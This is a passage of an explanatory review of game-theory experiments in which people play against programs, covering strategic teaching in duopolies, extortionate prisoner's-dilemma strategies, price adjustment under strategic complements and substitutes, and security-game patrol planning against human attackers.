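On average, people earned more than every program except the imitator. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit against the first three programs, while repeat players exceeded it against best response and fictitious play. Repeat players on the internet had chosen to come back, so their results may partly reflect who enjoyed the game or was good at it.

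People gained an advantage almost immediately against the best-response program, but only gradually against fictitious play. Each new output barely changed the record that fictitious play relied on, so players had to keep their output high for many rounds before the program reduced its own. Dürsch and colleagues use the term "strategic teaching" for accepting lower profits for a while to change how the opponent plays later.

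The simplest way to lead the best-response program was to keep producing a lot. Nineteen percent of first-time players and 32 percent of repeat players produced at least 50 units in 36 or more of the 40 rounds. One of the most successful players produced 55 units in every round.

Another player found something better than leadership, a cycle of four outputs. The table shows how it works, leaving out the program's random variation.

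| Her output | Program's output | Profit per unit | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −1 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 38 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 35 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 39 | 1,638 |

She flooded the market in one round, which drove the program out in the next. She then earned high profits for three rounds while it recovered. She averaged 1,520 per round, more than a leader's 1,458 and only 2 points below the best possible cycle. She said she had "tried to trick him". The trick works because the program responds only to the last round. Other ways of learning can limit how much a leader extracts.

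Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who always knew the program's next move and best-responded to it, ignoring how its choice would affect later rounds. Repeat players earned more than this perfect predictor against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement programs. They could not have predicted better, so they must have gained by influencing what the programs did next. When both firms simply best-respond, they settle near 36 units each and neither leads.

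The imitator was hard to teach this way. Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. The imitator therefore copied increases in the person's output but not cuts. If she produced 54 to lead, it would produce 54 too, and neither would make a profit. If she then cut back to 27, it would keep producing 54 and earn 1,458 to her 729, becoming the leader without predicting anything.

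People earned less than half as much against the imitator, which they could not teach, as against the first three programs. The imitator did not earn much either, and both sides' profits fell as the rounds went on. The fictitious-play program, which people did teach to yield, earned over 1,000 points per round in the later rounds, more than any other program.

High outputs alone are weak evidence of teaching, because people also produced a lot against the imitator, where doing so hurt them. Some of the high output came from having no money at stake, since average output was about 48 units when the laboratory paid everyone a flat €10 and 42 when it paid for profits. The slow gains against fictitious play and the four-round cycle are better evidence that some people were planning ahead.

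People also played more aggressively against the programs than they do against each other. In an earlier experiment with a similar market, pairs of people produced about 9 percent less than the equilibrium amount. Against the programs, people produced 33 percent more than the equilibrium amount overall, and 17 percent more in the laboratory. They may have cared less about being fair to a program than to a person, or expected a program to give way more easily.

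### How extortion works

A program can lead people too, and it does not need a model of them. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found rules that let one player tie the other's score to its own in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used the standard payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An extortionate rule ensures that, over a long game,

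s_X − 1 = χ × (s_Y − 1)

Here s_X is the extortioner's average score, s_Y is the other player's, and χ (chi) is a number greater than 1. The extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is always χ times the other player's surplus.

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. The table shows one rule with a multiple of 3, where the "gap" is the program's surplus minus three times the person's.

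| Last round | Program's payoff | Person's payoff | Gap | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 85% |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 50% |
| Only the person cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 27% |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

To find the chance in the last column, start with the program's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and add the gap divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/26, or 85 percent. (The number 26 only sets how strongly the program reacts. Any number from 13 up would work.)

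Over a long game, the program can't keep becoming more or less cooperative, so these adjustments must average out to zero. The gaps must then average zero too, which makes the program's surplus three times the person's. The person can influence how large the surpluses are, but nothing she does changes the ratio between them.

If she always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. She earns 3 in each of those rounds and nothing in the rest, so she averages 1.91 while the program averages 3.73. If she always defects, both average 1. Always cooperating is therefore her best response, even though it gives the program most of the gain.

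Extortion is a form of leadership, since the program commits to a rule and the person adapts to it. A longer memory would not help the person, because Press and Dyson proved that for any strategy that uses more of the past than the opponent remembers, some strategy limited to the opponent's memory gives the same scores.

The program can't raise its multiple without limit, because she needs a reason to cooperate. With a multiple of 5, full cooperation earns her 1.59 and the program 3.94. As the multiple grows, her score falls towards 1, which she could get by defecting.

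Someone who understands the rule may refuse to cooperate, hoping the extortioner will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might change its rule. If it has set its rule and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", refusing only lowers both scores.

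Extortion works badly against another extortioner, because if each side's surplus must be three times the other's, both must be zero. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised this problem in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result. In the same discussion, Dyson described a computer tournament in which an extortionate strategy won many of its pairings but had a low total score, while a generous strategy did the opposite.

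### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs. The researchers did not tell the students how many rounds there would be, or whether their opponent was a person or a program. Each point was worth 10 cents.

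Two of the programs were extortionate, and the stronger one used a multiple of 3. The other two were generous, meaning they always cooperated after the student cooperated and sometimes forgave a defection. When the stronger generous program scored below the mutual cooperation score, it fell short by three times as much as the student did. Against any of the four programs, a student would earn the most by always cooperating.

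Both extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents per round and the mild one 20.8, while the generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. Judging from their total earnings, the students made about 13 cents per round against the strong extortioner and 28 against the most generous program.

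Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against the extortioners and 68 percent against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortioners did not cooperate at all, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs. Cooperating 10 percent less against the strong extortioner cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues therefore interpret the refusals to cooperate as costly punishment.

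The students may also have been following a simpler habit. They cooperated 81 percent of the time after their partner had cooperated, but only 22 percent after it had defected. Someone who usually copies her partner's last move will cooperate less with a partner that often defects, whether or not she means to punish it. Students playing an extortioner would also find it harder to learn that cooperation benefits them, because the program often defects after they cooperate.

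*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested whether more time and more information would change the result. The researchers used the strong extortionate and strong generous programs from the earlier experiment, with 256 students in eight groups of 32. Half of the students played at least 500 rounds and half at least 60. The researchers told half of all the students that they faced "a fixed computer program" and the others only that they faced a fixed opponent.

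| Length of game | Students knew it was a program | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No clear difference | Generosity earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortion earned more | Generosity earned more |

In the long games where students knew they faced a program, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one averaged 2.26. These students cooperated with the extortionate program in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. Students who did not know they faced a program became less cooperative with the extortionate one over 500 rounds, so extra time alone did not help it.

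Even in these games, the extortioner's overall average was just below the 3 points that mutual cooperation earns, and well below the 3.73 it could have earned from a partner who always cooperated. It rose above 3 only towards the end, reaching 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. The generous program did poorly partly because many students also failed to cooperate with it. They cooperated in only 65 percent of rounds, although defecting cost them money.

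Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to learn how a program with random choices behaves. Both explanations are plausible. Tan and colleagues' investors were also slower to withdraw from an unreliable partner when they believed it was an AI. But people who are told they face a fixed program also learn that refusing to cooperate won't change its behaviour, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facing a machine from the effect of facing an opponent who will never give in. Researchers could separate the two by having people play against a person who had publicly committed to the same rule.

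### Bonuses, power and reputation

If people refuse extortion because they hope for better terms, the outcome should depend on what the extortioner stands to lose by holding out. Becks and Milinski studied this in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) by having pairs of students play 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, one student could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10 percent ahead. In others, either student could win it, and the rest had no bonus.

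Without a bonus, players cooperated in 55 percent of rounds, and some behaved like the generous programs. With a bonus, cooperation fell to 35 percent. Players who acted like extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players, so extortion paid only because of the bonus. A machine whose designers reward it for beating its partner could hold out in the same way, even when both sides would earn more if it gave in.

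Power over the other player can also make refusal less effective. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one student play separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners at the same time. In one version, the student could replace either partner with a waiting player every ten rounds. Whoever was waiting earned nothing, so a partner who resisted risked losing their income without changing the student's behaviour.

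Thirteen of the 29 students who could replace their partners behaved as extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who couldn't. Extortioners cooperated less than their partners, but partners who cooperated more with them earned more. Extortioners made 27.1 cents per game, compared with 22.1 for the other students who could replace partners and 16.1 for the extortioners' own partners. Part of the difference in earnings follows from the definition, which counted students as extortioners only if their partners cooperated more than they did. But the higher share of extortioners among students who could replace partners suggests that this power did encourage extortion.

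Milinski (2021) concludes in *Extortion*, a review of this research, that about 40 percent of people may be potential extortioners. The experiments behind that figure gave people either a bonus for winning or the power to replace their partners, and the same research found little extortion when neither was present. The figure may therefore reflect the incentives more than people's characters.

A leader's commitment also has to be visible. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) showed this with a trust game in which one player can take advantage of a partner by cooperating only some of the time. The partner does best to cooperate as long as the player cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Players met a new partner every round. In one version, the partner saw how often the player had cooperated in all earlier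 rounds. In the other, the partner saw only the player's most recent choice.

When partners could see how often a player had made each choice overall, 10 of 29 players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. When players chose a strategy in advance and a computer carried it out, 17 of 29 did so. None of the 27 players whose partners saw only the latest choice did so, with or without the computer. A partner who sees only one defection can't tell whether the player defects a quarter of the time or always, so the player gains nothing by keeping to a mostly cooperative plan.

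This gives a machine with a long public record an advantage over a person who meets each partner only once. Security agencies can use the same kind of commitment when attackers can observe how often the agencies patrol each target.

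## Price-setting games where naive players move sophisticated ones

A leader influences others by committing to a choice and letting them adapt. People can also influence better-informed players unintentionally, by making predictable mistakes. If many sellers set their prices too high, a seller who predicts this has to decide whether to raise or lower their own price in response.

Prices are often strategic complements, meaning that a seller wants to charge more when rivals charge more. Outputs in the quantity duopoly were strategic substitutes, so a firm wanted to produce less when its rival produced more. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), Haltiwanger and Waldman studied markets that mix naive players, who misjudge what others will do, with sophisticated players, who predict everyone correctly, including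 the naive. Sophisticated players partly imitate naive players' errors under complements and partly offset them under substitutes.

### How far a mistake spreads

A simple version of the argument needs only one equation. Suppose a share n of the sellers in a large market charge d more than the equilibrium price. The other sellers know this and best-respond. Their best price changes by b for each unit change in the average price, so b is positive under complements and negative under substitutes. If the average price is too high by a, each sophisticated seller charges b × a above the equilibrium. The average error is therefore

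a = n·d + (1 − n)·b·a

which gives

a = n·d / (1 − b(1 − n))

The table shows the average error as a percentage of d.

| Share of naive sellers | If the others ignored the error | Complements (b = 0.8) | Substitutes (b = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 83% | 36% |
| One in ten | 10% | 36% | 6% |

Suppose one seller in ten charges $10 too much, which raises the average price by $1. Under complements, each of the other nine then wants to charge 80 cents more, which adds 72 cents to the average. That increase gives them a reason to raise their prices again, in ever smaller steps, until the average is $3.57 too high. The naive seller adds only $1 of this, and the sophisticated sellers add the rest. A small naive minority matters because everyone who predicts it correctly has a reason to move in the same direction. Under substitutes, the others cut their prices by 47 cents each, and the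 average ends up only 58 cents too high.

The two-thirds guessing game is a game of complements with b equal to 2/3. If half of a large group guesses 50 and the rest predict the average correctly, the formula gives an average of 37.5 and a sophisticated guess of 25. Both are close to the numbers from Nagel's classroom. The half-and-half split is only an illustration, but it shows how skilled players can end up far from the equilibrium of 0 without making a mistake.

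### Prices after a cut in the money supply

In *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Fehr and Tyran (2000) tested whether small individual errors can have large effects on prices. Money illusion means confusing an amount of money with what it can buy. Someone with this illusion may resist a general fall in prices because her income falls too, even though it buys as much as before.

Students played in groups of four, and each chose a whole-number price from 1 to 30 in every round. Their earnings depended on their own price and the average price of the other three, and the most profitable price rose with that average. Halfway through, the researchers cut the money supply to a third of its original level, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but left real earnings in equilibrium unchanged. They announced the change, handed out new payoff tables and gave the students time to study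 them. Changing a price cost nothing, so if all the players had expected the new equilibrium, they could have moved to it at once.

The experiment varied how payoffs were shown and who the opponents were. Some students saw their real payoffs, while others saw nominal payoffs, which they had to divide by the other players' average price to get the real ones. Some played against three other students, and others against three computers that always best-responded. Students facing computers had a sheet showing exactly how the computers would respond to each price, so they didn't have to guess.

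The table shows average prices after the cut. For games against computers, it includes only the students' prices.

| Opponents | Payoffs shown | Students | 1st round | 5th round | 10th round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Real | 22 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Computers | Nominal | 24 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| People | Real | 40 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| People | Nominal | 44 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 8.6 |

All the students who saw real payoffs and 80 percent of those who saw nominal payoffs adjusted immediately when they played against computers. The illusion therefore caused only a few mistakes when students did not have to predict other people. When students played against each other, average prices stayed significantly above the equilibrium for two rounds with real payoffs and for twelve with nominal ones. Over the first ten rounds, groups with nominal payoffs lost 26 percent of their potential earnings,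 and groups with real payoffs lost about 14 percent.

Most students chose well given what they expected others to charge. In the first ten rounds after the cut, 80 percent of choices in the groups with nominal payoffs were exact best responses to the student's own forecast of the others' average price. Their forecasts, however, adjusted slowly. Afterwards, 55 percent of these students agreed at least weakly that they had expected others to mistake high nominal payoffs for high real ones.

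Nominal tables also require more arithmetic, which might have slowed the students down. To check the role of money illusion, Fehr and Tyran ran a version with another 96 students in which the money supply rose and the equilibrium price doubled from 12.5 to 25. The arithmetic was just as hard, but groups with nominal payoffs reached the equilibrium in only three rounds. This fits money illusion better than difficulty with arithmetic, since people have less reason to resist a change that makes their payoffs look larger. Noussair, Richter and Tyran also found that prices in an experimental asset market responded differently to inflationary and deflationary shocks.

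A player who predicted the others perfectly would have avoided nearly all the losses, but would not have made extra money from their mistakes. In the payoff tables for the version with a rising money supply, the best response earned between 37 and 40 points whatever the others charged, compared with 40 at the equilibrium.

### Complements against substitutes

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) reports a later experiment that compared the two kinds of game directly. Seventy-six students in Zurich played in ten groups under complements and nine under substitutes. After 15 rounds, the researchers halved the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Both conditions had the same equilibrium, the same equilibrium payoffs and the same loss of payoff for a forecasting error of any given size. They differed only in the direction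 of the best response. As the others' average price rose, a player's best response rose one for one under complements and fell one for one under substitutes, except close to the equilibrium, where it stayed fixed.

| After the cut | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first round (equilibrium 12.5) | 19.1 | 11.3 |
| Average forecast in the first round | 20.5 | 13.4 |
| Students choosing exactly their equilibrium price in the third round | 28% | 92% |
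| Rounds in which the average price differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

All these students saw nominal payoffs. In separate groups that saw real payoffs, the delay under complements was four rounds instead of eight. Fehr and Tyran attribute the remaining delay to anchoring, which here means adjusting too little from the old price.

In the first round after the cut, 23 percent of the students under complements went straight to the new equilibrium, expecting others to do the same. Like someone who guesses 0 in Nagel's classroom, they had analyzed the game correctly but misjudged what the group would do.

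Fehr and Tyran also simulated groups that mixed naive players, who expected the last round's average price to continue, with sophisticated ones, who predicted everyone correctly. The sophisticated players knew how many naive players were in the group.

| Naive players out of four | Rounds to reach equilibrium, complements | Rounds to reach equilibrium, substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 12 | 12 |
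| Three | 11 | 3 |
| One | 4 | 2 |

A single sophisticated player was therefore enough to stabilise a group under substitutes, but made almost no difference under complements. Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory predicts this pattern. However, no single mix of players matched the data from both conditions. The substitutes data looked like groups with one naive player, while the complements data, after the first round, looked like groups of four naive players.

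The type of game seems to have affected how carefully students predicted each other. If everyone had expected the old price to continue after the cut, their forecasts would have been off by about 2 units under complements and by 22 to 24 under substitutes. The larger error lowers payoffs more and is easier to notice. In terms of the formula, n depends on b, so complements may both amplify naive errors and leave more people making them.

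The same difference appears in estimates of reasoning depth. Fehr and Tyran fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the first round after the cut and classified 61 percent of students as level 0 under complements, but only 8 percent under substitutes. The estimated average was about 0.5 steps of reasoning under complements and 2.5 under substitutes. Students from the same university are unlikely to differ this much in ability, so a low estimate can reflect a game that gives people little reason to think further.

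Fehr and Tyran made the game artificial on purpose. In pilot sessions with a more realistic market, students tried to keep prices high together, which made it hard to tell slow adjustment from attempted collusion. Fehr and Tyran therefore removed the incentive to collude. They suspect that real prices adjust even more slowly because firms still have that incentive.

### Markets that run on forecasts

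The same contrast appears in markets where people only forecast prices. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compares two kinds of market. In one, higher forecasts raise the price, as happens when speculators buy an asset because they expect it to go up. In the other, higher forecasts lower the price, as happens when farmers who expect a high price grow more. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, describes 78 participants in 13 markets of six, all paid for accuracy.

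Kirchkamp, in his *Discussion of "Price Stability and Volatility in Markets"*, gives the two pricing rules. Leaving out a random term, they are:

- Speculative market: price = 20/21 × (3 + average forecast)
- Farm market: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets. If all six people forecast 70, the speculative market produces a price of 69.5, so they miss by only half a unit and have little reason to change their minds. In the farm market, the same forecasts produce a price of 50.5, so they miss by 19.5.

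One stubborn person can also have a large effect. Suppose she always forecasts 70 while the other five forecast the price correctly. In the speculative market, the price settles at 67.7 because the other five forecast 67.7 too. In the farm market, it settles at 59.1.

The results fit this logic. Heemeijer and colleagues found that prices in the farm markets quickly converged to the equilibrium, while prices in the speculative markets were prone to large fluctuations and long departures from it. The formula can explain the long departures but not the fluctuations, because it assumes that naive players always make the same error, whereas real participants changed their forecasts as prices moved.

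### When algorithms set most of the prices

If algorithms replaced most human traders or price-setters, n would fall, but a small n can still matter when complements are strong. When only 1 percent of sellers are naive, the average error is 5 percent of the naive sellers' error if b is 0.8 and 17 percent if b is 0.95. Where some traders are much larger than others, n should measure naive traders' share of influence on the price. For human traders, that share may be far below their share of the headcount.

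The formula also assumes that the algorithms correctly estimate how many people make the error and how large it is. Suppose one seller in ten is a person who charges d too much, and the rest are algorithms that all use the same estimate of how common such people are. The next table shows how the average error changes with that estimate.

| Share of mistaken people the algorithms expect | Average error, complements (b = 0.8) | Average error, substitutes (b = −0.8) |
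|---|---|---|
| None | 10% of d | 10% of d |
| One in ten (correct) | 36% of d | 6% of d |
| Two in ten | 50% of d | 1% of d |

Under complements, algorithms with an accurate model of people keep the market further from equilibrium than algorithms that ignore human error. Each owner would still want the accurate model, because ignoring the error means charging less than the most profitable price. Algorithms could reach the same result without knowing the share in advance if they repeatedly adjusted to the last average price and the people kept making the same mistake.

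Fehr and Tyran's computer opponents show this kind of imitation. After the money supply fell, a student whose equilibrium price was 3 could see from her sheet that if she charged 13 instead, the three computers would raise their average price from 7 to 13. Although the computers made no mistakes of their own, her error of 10 would therefore have raised the average price in the group of four by 7.

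Prices still adjusted quickly in those games because few students made the error. Each student knew how the computers would respond and could pick the most profitable price without predicting anyone's behavior. Programs with a known strategy also reduced mispricing in the asset market that March reviewed, but the programs did not adapt to human mistakes, so that result is weak evidence about algorithms that predict mistakes and trade on them.

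Neither experiment tests the formula directly, because neither varied the share of algorithms in a mixed group. A better test would vary that share under both complements and substitutes, and tell only some of the people how the algorithms set their prices. If the formula is right, replacing a few people with accurate predictors should quickly stabilise prices under substitutes but make little difference under complements. If people hold back mainly because they cannot tell what others will do, publishing the algorithms' pricing rule might help more than improving their forecasts.

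## Security patrols planned against human attackers

Since 2007, police, coast guards and park rangers have used programs to plan patrols, and the designers have had to decide how far to trust a model of the people the patrols are meant to stop. A security agency that misjudges its attackers may leave a valuable target almost unguarded, whereas a pricing algorithm that misjudges how often people make mistakes usually loses only a little profit.

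Researchers call this planning problem a security game. A defender with too few guards to cover every target decides how often to guard each one, then randomly chooses where the guards go each day according to those frequencies. The attacker can watch for weeks and learn how often each target has a guard, but can't know where the guards will be on the day of the attack. The defender is therefore a Stackelberg leader that commits to probabilities instead of a single action.

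### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 6 and 2. An attack on an unguarded target gains its full value and an attack on a guarded one gains nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard is at the first target with probability x, the attacker can expect:

- At the first target: 6 × (1 − x)
- At the second target: 2 × x

When x is 0.75, an attack on either target has an expected value of 1.5. Guarding the first target less often would raise that value for the first target, and guarding it more often would raise it for the second. The 75 percent plan therefore limits the expected loss to 1.5, whatever the attacker knows or thinks.

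A defender that expects mistakes can try to do better. In a quantal response model, people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of attacking target i is

q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_k e^(λU_k)

Here U_i is the attacker's expected payoff from attacking target i, and λ (lambda) is the attacker's precision. When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ rises, the attacker picks the best target more reliably.

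Against an attacker with a precision of 0.5, the defender can guard the first target 90 percent of the time. Attacking the first target is then worth only 0.6 and attacking the second is worth 1.8, but the attacker still chooses the first about 35 percent of the time. The table compares the defender's expected loss under three plans.

| Attacker | First target guarded 75% | Guarded 80% | Guarded 90% |
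|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Precision 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Precision 1 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Fully rational | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

Moving from 75 to 90 percent leaves the defender 0.13 better off if the model is right and 0.30 worse off if the attacker is fully rational. The move helps on average only if fewer than about 29 percent of attackers are fully rational. It also fails to help if attackers make mistakes but are twice as precise as the defender believed. The 80 percent plan is a better choice because it keeps nearly two-thirds of the gain with a third of the risk.

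### Attackers who see little or choose loosely

In this example, a mistake by the attacker can never hurt the defender, because one side's loss is the other's gain. In most real cases, the two sides value targets differently. Two airport terminals might be almost equally attractive to an attacker, even though an attack on one would do far more damage. If a plan relies on the attacker slightly preferring the less damaging terminal, a small mistake by the attacker could lead to an attack on the other one.

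Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, wrote a program called COBRA to deal with two kinds of human error. The first is anchoring. People who know nothing about a set of options tend to treat them as equally likely, and they move away from that assumption slowly. If the defender chooses each of n options with some probability x, COBRA assumes the attacker believes the probability to be

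x′ = α × (1/n) + (1 − α) × x

The number α (alpha) is 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing and 0 for one who knows the plan exactly. In the two-target example, suppose α is 0.5 and the guard covers the first target 90 percent of the time. The attacker believes the coverage is 70 percent, expects 1.8 from the first target and 1.4 from the second, and attacks the first. That attack is actually worth 0.6. An attacker who watched for longer would attack the second target instead, which is worth 1.8.

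The second kind of error is imprecise choice. COBRA assumes that the attacker may pick any target whose expected payoff is within a margin ε of the best one. It chooses the plan that gives the defender the best result in the worst of these cases.

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA with 218 people in a game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Players chose one of eight doors, three of which had guards. Before choosing, they saw where the guards had been in zero, five or twenty earlier rounds, or were told the exact probabilities of where the guards would be. The researchers used four payoff sets, each listing both sides' reward and penalty for every door. They compared COBRA mainly with DOBSS, the program the airport was using, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker.

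The danger of that assumption was clearest in the first payoff set. If players had responded as DOBSS predicted, the defender would have earned at least 0.39 points. Only 5 of 40 players chose a door that gave the defender that much, even when they knew the exact probabilities. The defender averaged −2.19 points with DOBSS, compared with −0.33 for the best version of COBRA in the original tests.

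COBRA also did clearly better than DOBSS in three of the four payoff sets when players had seen nothing, but DOBSS did clearly better in the third payoff set when players knew the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues later found a value of α with which COBRA earned more than DOBSS there with a new group of players, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the value after seeing the results. They had also picked three of the payoff sets because small mistakes by the attacker would hurt the defender, the situation COBRA was built for.

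Players who were told the exact probabilities had nothing to estimate, so an α of 0 should have worked best. In three payoff sets, an intermediate value worked better, so α seems to measure more than what attackers misperceive. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about a complicated patrol plan even when they can see it.

### Patrols fitted to noisy choices

COBRA treats every target within the margin as equally possible and every target outside it as impossible. Quantal response replaces this cut-off with a gradual decline. A program called BRQR, introduced in 2011, puts the quantal response formula into the defender's calculation and chooses the patrol probabilities that maximise

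Σ_i q_i × (defender's expected payoff if the attacker chooses target i)

In these games, the attacker sees the defender's plan before choosing a target, so the attacker's "I think that you think" steps don't matter. For this reason, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) leaves out level-k reasoning, which models those steps. The defender needs only a good forecast of how people choose among targets with known odds.

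Yang and colleagues tested BRQR and other methods on seven payoff sets. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and between 80 and 91 people played each version of the game. With its precision set to 0.55, a value fitted to earlier players' choices, BRQR did clearly better than DOBSS in six sets and than COBRA in five. In all seven, it also did better than a cautious plan that ignores how people choose and assumes the attacker will always pick the target that hurts the defender most.

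BRQR also did better in all seven sets than a plan based on prospect theory with standard published settings. In that theory, people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. But the plan assumed that every attacker would pick the single target that looked best to someone with those biases. Allowing for inconsistent choices seems to have mattered more than modeling attitudes to risk.

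Yang and colleagues then added one more assumption to the model, that attackers are especially drawn to the least guarded target. Eighty people played games with four new sets of payoffs. The addition clearly helped in the two sets where the defender stood to lose a lot from an attack on that target, and made no clear difference in the other two.

### Planning without a fitted model

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) questioned whether a defender needs to forecast attackers' choices at all. Their program, MATCH, still works out the attacker's best target, but it limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker chooses another one:

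defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's own loss from choosing that target

Suppose a plan makes one target worth 2.0 to the attacker and another worth 1.8. The defender would lose 1 if the first were attacked and 5 if the second were. With β (beta) set to 1, MATCH would reject this plan, because an attacker who chose the second target by mistake would lose 0.2, while the defender would lose 4 more than expected. A β of 0 gives the purely cautious plan, and a very large β gives the standard plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

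The researchers compared MATCH with BRQR on 100 new payoff sets, with 25 to 42 online players for each. They left β at 1 without tuning it. MATCH did clearly better in 42 sets and BRQR in 6, and there was no clear difference in the other 52.

Much of BRQR's trouble came from poor forecasts. In 83 of the 100 sets, players' choices differed significantly from the quantal response model's predictions. Even in the 17 sets where they did not differ significantly, BRQR won only three and MATCH won two.

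A single precision value also failed to describe people across payoff sets. When Pita and colleagues fitted it separately to 15 of the sets that MATCH had won, the values ranged from 0.01, which is close to random choice, to 1.39. They then ran those sets again with 41 players. MATCH still did clearly better in eight, and BRQR in none. The comparison was hard on BRQR because it included only sets that BRQR had already lost. Still, the range of values is a problem for any defender that hopes to measure precision in one place and use it in another.

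### A better model of what attackers look at

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) defended modeling by changing what the model assumed people care about. Plain quantal response assumes they calculate an expected payoff, multiplying each reward and penalty by its probability. The new model, subjective-utility quantal response or SUQR, assumes that they just weigh the three visible numbers and add them up:

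Û_i = w₁ × (chance of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty)

The attacker then chooses among the targets by the same formula as before, with Û_i in place of λU_i. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on that target, relative to any other, by about 63 percent. One more point of reward raises those odds by about 45 percent. The guard has the same effect whether the stakes are large or small, whereas for someone calculating expected payoffs the effect would depend on the stakes.

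SUQR's predictions fitted players' choices in 51 of the 100 payoff sets from the MATCH experiment, compared with 8 for plain quantal response. Pita and colleagues had counted 17 for plain quantal response, so the two tests were not identical. The researchers then tested a program that planned patrols with SUQR against MATCH on 22 payoff sets, which they chose so that the programs would produce different plans. The table includes the earlier BRQR result for comparison.

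| Comparison | Attackers | Payoff sets | Fitted model clearly better | No clear difference | MATCH clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRQR and MATCH | Online workers | 100 | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Online workers | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR and improved MATCH | Online workers | 22 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Intelligence experts | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR and MATCH, 24 targets | Online workers | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
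| SUQR and MATCH, 24 targets, new weights | Online workers | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH in the third row measured the attacker's losses with SUQR's weights and used SUQR to choose β. Its results were close to those of the full model, so most of the advantage seems to come from knowing what people pay attention to. A defender can use that knowledge while still limiting the damage from unexpected choices.

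The 27 intelligence experts were current or former members of what Nguyen and colleagues describe as the best unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. They were somewhat harder to exploit than the online workers, with an estimated precision of 0.91 compared with 0.77, and the SUQR plan had a small advantage over MATCH against them. But the SUQR plan still did better than DOBSS in all 22 payoff sets, and clearly better in 19, so even trained people were far from the perfect attacker that DOBSS assumes.

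In the larger game with 24 targets and nine guards, the old weights worked less well. Refitting them to 388 choices from that game restored the advantage. The weights kept the same order of importance for all three groups, with the guard first, but their sizes changed. Nguyen and colleagues had limited access to the experts, so they could not test new weights on them. An agency would face the same difficulty with real attackers.

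### Airports, harbours and wildlife parks

The first deployed systems made little use of these models. ARMOR has scheduled security staff at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007, and a similar system began scheduling US federal air marshals in October 2009. ARMOR used DOBSS. Pita and colleagues suggested in 2010 that planning for human error might improve the airport's security.

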